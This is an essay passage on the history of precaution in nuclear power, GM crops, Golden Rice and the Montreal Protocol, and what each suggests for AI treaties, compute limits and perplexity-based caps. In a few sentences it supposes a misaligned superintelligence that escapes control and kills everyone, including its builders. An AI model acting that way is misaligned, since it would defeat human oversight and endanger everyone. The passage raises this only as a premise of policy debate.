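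Nuclear construction costs rose steeply in the United States, but they rose much less in many other countries and fell in some countries and periods, which suggests that nuclear technology does not inevitably become more expensive. These findings come from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. In The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus adds that about a third of the American fleet was under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and that the rest of the world went on building.

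These figures show that something about America mattered, but that could be its regulators or its many separate utilities ordering customised plants. They are also "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object to this exclusion and say the study ignores problems with the French data. Their objection about interest is serious, because overnight costs leave out much of the damage that delay does.

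In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that construction costs across 107 American plants more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering services and supervision, rather than from hardware and the labour of installing it.

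They then examined why costs rose for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Between 1976 and 2017, safety staff and procedures interfering with work on site accounted for about 30% of the increase, and redesign for roughly another 30%. The rest came from crews getting slower for other reasons, such as low morale and missing materials. People often quote the first 30% as regulation's share of the cost growth of whole plants, as IFP does. But it covers the direct costs of one building, which made up only 3–4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. It is probably too low even for that building, since safety was one reason for the redesign.

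Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much regulation added to the total cost of nuclear plants. It was probably a major cause of high costs in the United States, but changing the rules during construction seems to have done more harm than their strictness. The US Navy is extremely strict about reactor safety and has often kept its costs under control, largely by freezing designs early and repeating them. It used one reactor model in 98 submarines. Its nuclear ships still cost more than conventional ones, so steadier rules would have reduced the cost of civilian plants, but not necessarily enough to make them cheap.

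The economist John Quiggin (2023) thinks Andreessen chose the wrong technology to celebrate. By 2023 the world was adding about 400 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, almost as much as the capacity of all its nuclear plants. This is a good reason to doubt that the loss of nuclear power was permanent, but it is less reassuring about the decades before solar became cheap, when the usual alternative to nuclear was coal.

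### Reactor rules as a model for AI

Some people who want more caution with AI admire the nuclear industry. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that a single human mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote.

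The headline of Chen (2026), *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, presented this as a demand for regulation. But the passages quoted by Constantin and in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* concern how a laboratory operates, and a company could follow them without a licence. Others have called for licensing, including Sam Altman, who asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable AI systems.

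AI regulators could more easily avoid tightening the rules partway through a project. A training run takes months rather than the years needed to build a reactor, so they could fix the rules for one run and revise them before the next. Knowing what to test would be harder. Nuclear regulators imagined particular failures and required several independent defences against each, but still missed some failures. AI researchers understand their systems much less well than nuclear engineers understand reactors, so an AI regulator might have to approve models without good evidence of safety or refuse nearly all of them.

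The US government is meanwhile trying to loosen nuclear regulation. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within eighteen months and to reconsider its standard that radiation exposure be "as low as reasonably achievable". In January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told his department to drop that standard. The standard may not be the main cause of high costs, since IFP points out that every country and the US Navy have adopted it. An earlier reform backfired. In the 1990s the government combined the two licences reactors needed into one, and builders then found that even small departures from the approved design needed more approvals. If costs stay high under the looser rules, the case against regulation will look weaker.

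### Europe's halt on GM crops

The European Union approved no new GM crops from October 1998 until May 2004. No law required the halt. A group of governments, including France and Denmark, refused to support approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM food. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, where a panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused "undue delay". The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe, and it declined to say whether the precautionary principle was a general rule of international law.

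Critics of precaution can fairly cite the ruling, since the EU's own scientific committees had cleared several of the stalled products. But the precautionary principle had been in the EU's founding treaty since 1993, and the EU kept approving GM crops for years afterwards, so something else must explain why the approvals stopped when they did.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, emphasises political culture. In *Designs on Nature* (2005) she compares the United States, Britain and Germany, and argues that each has its own habits for deciding which experts and institutions to believe. In Britain, trust in official experts had just collapsed. Ministers had spent years insisting that British beef was safe, then admitted in March 1996 that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". American GM soya reached Europe later that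 year, mixed with ordinary soya and with no obvious benefit for shoppers. British supermarkets soon began removing GM ingredients without waiting for a ban.

This explains the timing better than the legal principle does. It also means that AI companies could win every argument about precaution and still lose public support if people decided that the companies or their regulators had concealed a danger.

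Campaigners against AI find the episode encouraging. In a 2023 study written for them, Charlie Harrison treats the European protests as evidence that a movement can stop a technology that large companies want. The protests did help to stop GM crops in Europe. But shoppers could easily refuse GM food because shops also sold ordinary food, and people who depend on AI at work would find it harder to give up. Farmers in North and South America also kept planting GM crops. A regional halt may satisfy people who don't want to eat GM food, but it would not protect anyone from an AI system built elsewhere.

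### Golden Rice

The most serious charge against opponents of GM crops concerns Golden Rice. Scientists added two genes to the rice so that its grain contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) cite estimates that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, more than half of whom die within a year of losing their sight. They calculated what India had lost by not approving the rice.

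They assumed that commercial varieties would have been available by 2002 and that their use would have risen slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. They converted the missed nutritional benefit into years of healthy life and estimated that about 1.4 million life-years were lost over a decade. If every loss were the death of a child who would otherwise have lived another sixty years, this would equal around 23,000 deaths.

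They also asked why a government would give up so large a benefit. Their answer was "perceived costs", which include anything politicians fear from approving the rice, such as losing votes, and can't be observed directly. In their model, a government can approve the rice now or wait for news about these costs. The news arrives at a random time and may show that the costs are zero. Waiting makes sense only if the perceived costs are high enough, which for India meant at least about $199 million a year.

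This second figure is the amount needed to make the government's delay look rational, given the other assumptions. It is meaningless if the rice wasn't ready, because India then had nothing to approve.

The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that Golden Rice was not ready, because it was still doing poorly in field trials. In 2017, Indian breeders reported that crossing a leading version of it with Swarna, a popular local rice, had produced stunted plants, because the inserted DNA had disrupted a gene that affects growth. By contrast, Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* told readers that regulatory approval was the only obstacle.

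The start date matters a great deal because adoption begins slowly, so a start in 2007 would have produced less than half of the ten-year benefit by 2012. Wesseler and Zilberman can reply that regulation slowed the breeding too. For example, regulators preferred plants without the antibiotic-resistance genes that laboratories use as markers, and removing those genes takes time. In *Golden Rice no progress to be seen do we still need it* (2016), they stood by their conclusion that "misguided regulations" had caused the loss of millions of healthy life-years. Regulation surely caused some of the delay, but 1.4 million life-years is closer to an upper limit than a central estimate.

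The Philippines offers better evidence against precaution. It approved Golden Rice for cultivation in 2021, and farmers had begun to grow it when the Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, citing the precautionary principle. By then, regulators in Bangladesh had been considering an application to grow the rice for more than six years. In December 2025, by contrast, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most GM rules if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. Crops with genes from unrelated species stay under the existing law.

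### Bounded harms and reversible caution

How relevant these cases are to AI depends partly on how bad the worst outcome could be. Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident so far, ruined a region but left the rest of Europe habitable. Harm on that scale can be weighed against the steady harm from coal, and nuclear power compares well. GM crops are more contested. Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues argued in 2014 that engineered genes could spread and do unlimited damage, and that the precautionary principle should therefore apply to GM crops but not to nuclear power. Decades of planting have produced no such disaster, and the reviews that Wesseler and Zilberman cite found no harm to human health.

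People who fear losing control of AI think it could kill everyone. Under the formula given earlier, a harm 999 times as large as the benefit lowers the probability threshold for blocking a technology to 0.1%. Andreessen's examples can't refute that reasoning, because a reactor accident could not cause a loss on this scale. But anyone can imagine a catastrophe, so people who rely on the formula still need evidence that the one they fear is likely enough to meet the threshold.

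It also matters whether a government can undo its caution, and both cases are discouraging. When American companies started building reactors again, they had lost suppliers and experienced workers. The two new reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, cost about twice the original estimate, and two in South Carolina were abandoned after their owners had spent $9 billion. Europe ended its halt on approvals in 2004, yet its farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize.

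A pause of a few months in AI would be much easier to reverse, since the researchers and chips would still be there. A halt of several decades would be more like the nuclear case. Heninger expects money and talent to leave the field during a long pause, and he sees this as an advantage because it would slow the advances that make a ban harder to enforce. It would also leave a country that changed its mind with few people who knew how to build AI safely.

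## The Montreal Protocol, 1987: a treaty to phase out CFCs

No country could have saved the ozone layer above it by giving up CFCs alone, because the gases mix through the whole atmosphere. Governments needed a treaty, and the one they signed in Montreal in 1987 has worked. Every country has since joined, and together they have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it bans.

### From a hypothesis to a phase-out

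Manufacturers liked CFCs because they are cheap, don't burn and aren't poisonous. They are also very stable, and in June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where that stability leads. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

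- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle many thousands of times. Ozone blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs also last for decades in the air, so the damage would continue long after production stopped.

Before anyone had observed a loss of ozone, American shoppers began avoiding spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned most sprays that used CFCs. Canada, Norway and Sweden also acted early. The European Community, which had large producers in Britain and France, did much less. Growing use of CFCs in refrigerants, foams and solvents soon made up for the decline in their use in spray cans.

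For a while, forecasts of ozone loss fell. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 16%, but in 1984 it put it at only 2–4%. When governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, they promised research and cooperation but no cuts in CFCs. It was a framework convention, which sets general aims and leaves binding limits to later protocols.

Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by 1999. In London in 1990, the members agreed to phase them out completely by 2000 instead. Rich countries later moved their deadline to 1996, while poorer countries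 had until 2010.

### What the negotiators knew

People often describe the treaty as a response to proof that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single international laboratory for the most powerful AI and a moratorium on training such systems anywhere else. They cite the treaty as a precedent and write that governments agreed to phase out CFCs when scientists discovered that the chemicals were creating a hole in the ozone layer.

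Governments agreed to the first limits on CFCs before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. In the summer of 1987 some scientists blamed chlorine, some thought winds were carrying ozone-poor air up from below, and a few suspected nitrogen compounds that form when the sun is active. Research aircraft were flying into the hole from southern Chile while the delegates met in Montreal. The researchers announced their first results, which pointed strongly to chlorine, about two weeks after the signing. An international panel concluded in March 1988 that CFCs were mainly to blame. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates had deliberately kept the unexplained hole out of the talks.

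This was the weak form of the precautionary principle, and the treaty's preamble mentions "precautionary measures" five years before the Rio Declaration. Laboratory work supported the chemical reactions Molina and Rowland had proposed, and measurements showed CFCs building up in the air. The main uncertainty was how much ozone the world would lose and how soon. The delegates agreed only to a halving, and waited for proof before they adopted the full phase-out.

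Hausenloy and colleagues therefore undersell their precedent, because their account would support someone who wants proof of harm before regulating AI. The protocol's history is good evidence for governments adopting moderate limits early and tightening them later, but weaker evidence for starting with a global moratorium.

### How the treaty works

Members limit each group of chemicals by how much ozone it destroys, not just by weight. Scientists give each chemical a score *w* for how much ozone a tonne of it destroys, compared with a tonne of CFC-11. A country's total for a group is the sum of *m* × *w*, where *m* is the number of tonnes of each chemical it uses (production plus imports minus exports). CFC-115 scores 0.6, so giving up 100 tonnes of it counts the same as giving up 60 tonnes of CFC-11. A country can therefore make the cheapest cuts within each group first.

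*From Particles to Policy* (2026), a study of how states might jointly manage solar geoengineering, attributes much of the treaty's success to the choice to limit the production and trade of CFCs rather than the thinning of the ozone layer. Officials can measure production and trade, whereas a limit on thinning would have led to long disputes over who had caused it.

Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. Members can then tighten the limits on a listed chemical, by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus, and the change binds everyone without new ratification. They have done this six times. Adding a chemical takes an amendment that each country must ratify. In effect the members deliberately built a regulatory ratchet, and few people regret it, because substitutes kept becoming available. Exceptions included methyl bromide, a fumigant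 for which American strawberry farmers won years of exemptions.

The treaty also bans members from trading the controlled chemicals, and many products containing them, with countries that haven't joined. A fund set up in 1990 pays poorer members' extra costs of complying.

The hardest test of enforcement came in the 2010s. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in 2018 that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before. Somebody was evidently still making it, although countries had reported almost no production. Researchers used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the extra emissions to eastern China, and campaigners found factories there using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. China cracked down, and emissions had dropped again by 2019.

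The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

### Why it succeeded

Benedick credits diplomacy, including American leadership and the persistence of Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran the UN Environment Programme. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues, less flatteringly, that the treaty was an extraordinary bargain for the United States. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion.

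By these figures, the United States needed little certainty about the science to justify the cuts. If the cuts cost $21 billion in any case and bring $3,600 billion in benefits only if the CFC hypothesis is right, they are worthwhile as long as its probability is above 21/3,600, or about 0.6%. The benefits are very uncertain, since they include lives saved as late as 2165, but if they were ten times smaller, the threshold would still be only about 6%. People who oppose costly limits on AI can fairly say that Montreal was an unusually easy case.

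American self-interest doesn't explain why nearly everyone else joined. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, emphasises the trade restrictions in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). In a simple version of his argument, cutting CFCs costs a country *c* and its own cuts bring it a smaller benefit *b*, so it would rather leave the work to others. Losing all trade in CFC products would cost it *t*. If a share *s* of its trading partners has joined, it does better by joining when *s* is greater than (*c* − *b*)/*t*. Countries therefore stay out until membership passes that share, and then they all want to join. This fits the rush of new members, but China and India held out until the 1990 meeting created the fund, so countries with large home markets apparently needed payment as well as the threat of losing trade.

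Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives more credit to expert assessment. He argues that scientific reports made little difference until a large international one in 1986 narrowed what the two sides could plausibly dispute. After 1987, engineers from the industries that used CFCs sat on the treaty's technical panels and found that they could eliminate the chemicals faster than expected. This probably best explains why the cuts got deeper.

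DuPont, the largest producer, stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980 and resumed it in 1986, when it came out in favour of international limits. It said that substitutes would take about five years, if customers would pay for them, so the common belief that it backed the treaty because it had substitutes ready to sell is mistaken. As late as the beginning of March 1988 it refused to stop making CFCs, but it changed its mind within weeks, when the scientific panel blamed them for ozone loss. Self-interest surely played a part, because a global rule would bind DuPont's European rivals too. Critics suspect Anthropic of a similar motive for supporting AI regulation, but DuPont's motive didn't make the treaty a bad rule.

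### Treaty proposals for AI

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about using a treaty to do so, Aaron Scher of MIRI (2025) mentions the CFC ban mainly to show that regulating AI internationally isn't a crazy idea. He points out that the market for CFCs was worth about $10 billion, whereas the stock of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was worth $4 trillion. This ratio of 400 exaggerates the difference, because a company's stock value isn't the size of a market. Scher's own rough guess is that the AI industry is about 30 times larger.

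Scher thinks it helps his case that a misaligned superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, would kill the people who built it along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have a reason to stop even if nobody else did, as the United States had with CFCs. But stopping alone wouldn't protect it from a superintelligence built elsewhere, and a government that doubted the danger would see stopping only as giving up an advantage.

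Other proposals borrow the two steps of Vienna and Montreal, a framework convention followed by a protocol with specific rules. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) weighs the case for a framework convention on AI. It would be easier to sign than a detailed treaty, and governments could fill in the rules as they learned more, but the rules might take too long. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases came into force eleven years after its parent convention. In a footnote, the paper mentions the Montreal Protocol, which followed the Vienna Convention in under three years, as an exception. The paper recommends a hybrid, with binding rules from the start where states already agree and a list of further protocols to negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates.

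*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes the reverse order, because AI is advancing faster than the ozone layer was thinning. States would immediately limit the computing power used in training and decide later when to relax the limit. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing it. If members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, any member could leave on four months' notice, a period based on the shortest time taken so far to build a large AI data centre.

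Finke is right about speed, but Vienna was easy to sign because it required no cuts, and his plan gives up that advantage. It also needs officials to loosen limits when due, whereas the ozone treaty's members have mostly had to tighten them. He found no stated conditions for ending a treaty altogether in any of the agreements he surveyed, including Vienna and Montreal.

### Substitutes, rivals and verification

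*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists conditions that helped the ozone treaty: scientific consensus, alternative technologies, and financial arrangements that made cooperation attractive to poorer countries. AI doesn't clearly meet any of them, though governments could find the money if they wanted a deal.

The most encouraging similarity is that a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and only a few train frontier AI. Chip production is even more concentrated. Scher estimates that about three factories make nearly all advanced processors. A treaty could therefore restrict chip sales to countries that refuse to join. But the United States has limited sales to China since 2022, so it has less left to threaten, and offering to lift the limits might work better.

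Substitutes are a bigger problem. Chemists in 1987 already had promising compounds to test as replacements for CFCs, but nobody knows whether a safe superintelligence is possible. Campaigners can reply that CFC substitutes weren't on sale then either, and that the treaty created the market for them. Hausenloy and colleagues hope for something similar, with their laboratory developing safer kinds of AI while narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging, carry on as before. They admit there is little evidence for their safer designs.

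Cheating on an AI treaty would also matter much more. The foam makers who used CFC-11 saved a little money and threatened nobody, while a government that secretly trained a powerful AI might gain a military advantage. Its rivals couldn't detect this by sampling the air. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a town. But Scher concedes that smaller ones, and compliance with a ban on research, would be much harder to check.

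### What to measure

Any limit on AI also needs a unit of measurement. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) counts the computing operations used in training. Like tonnes of CFCs, these are physical and countable. But while a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever makes it, better methods let AI developers get more capability from the same number of operations.

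In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring the model itself. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, he wants industry-wide limits with perplexity as the shared metric. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If it gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next in a test document, its perplexity is

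exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*).

A perplexity of 10 means that a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity.

A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as confidence in safety grows (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

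Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. He also thinks a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

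His objections are strong. A company could make a model slightly worse at predicting the test documents without making it much less capable elsewhere. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to carry out long tasks without improving its predictions. The ozone treaty had a similar problem, because companies replaced CFCs with HCFCs, related chemicals that also damage ozone, though much less. Members responded by adding HCFCs to the treaty's list of controlled chemicals. AI regulators could add measures too, but they would first have to notice what perplexity had missed. Perplexity might still be useful alongside limits on computing power and tests of dangerous abilities, since a company would find it harder to game all three at once.

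### The treaty that didn't transfer

Diplomats have tried to repeat Montreal's success with climate change. They adopted a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about 75% between 1990 and 2024. Sunstein attributes the difference to cost. He cites an estimate that Kyoto would have cost the United States, which never ratified it, $325 billion and brought the country only $12 billion in benefits. The trade restrictions Barrett discusses are also harder to apply, because almost every product takes fossil energy to make.

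Climate negotiators had a strong scientific consensus and still failed to stop emissions from rising, which suggests that evidence of danger may not be enough to produce an AI treaty. If AI becomes part of most work, limiting it may be more like limiting fossil fuels than banning a refrigerant.

The method did work for one part of the climate problem. Many companies had replaced CFCs and HCFCs with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase down HFCs too, and more than 170 countries have ratified the amendment. HFCs were a short list of products from an industry the treaty already covered. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but controlling them will limit AI only while the most capable systems need very large numbers of them.
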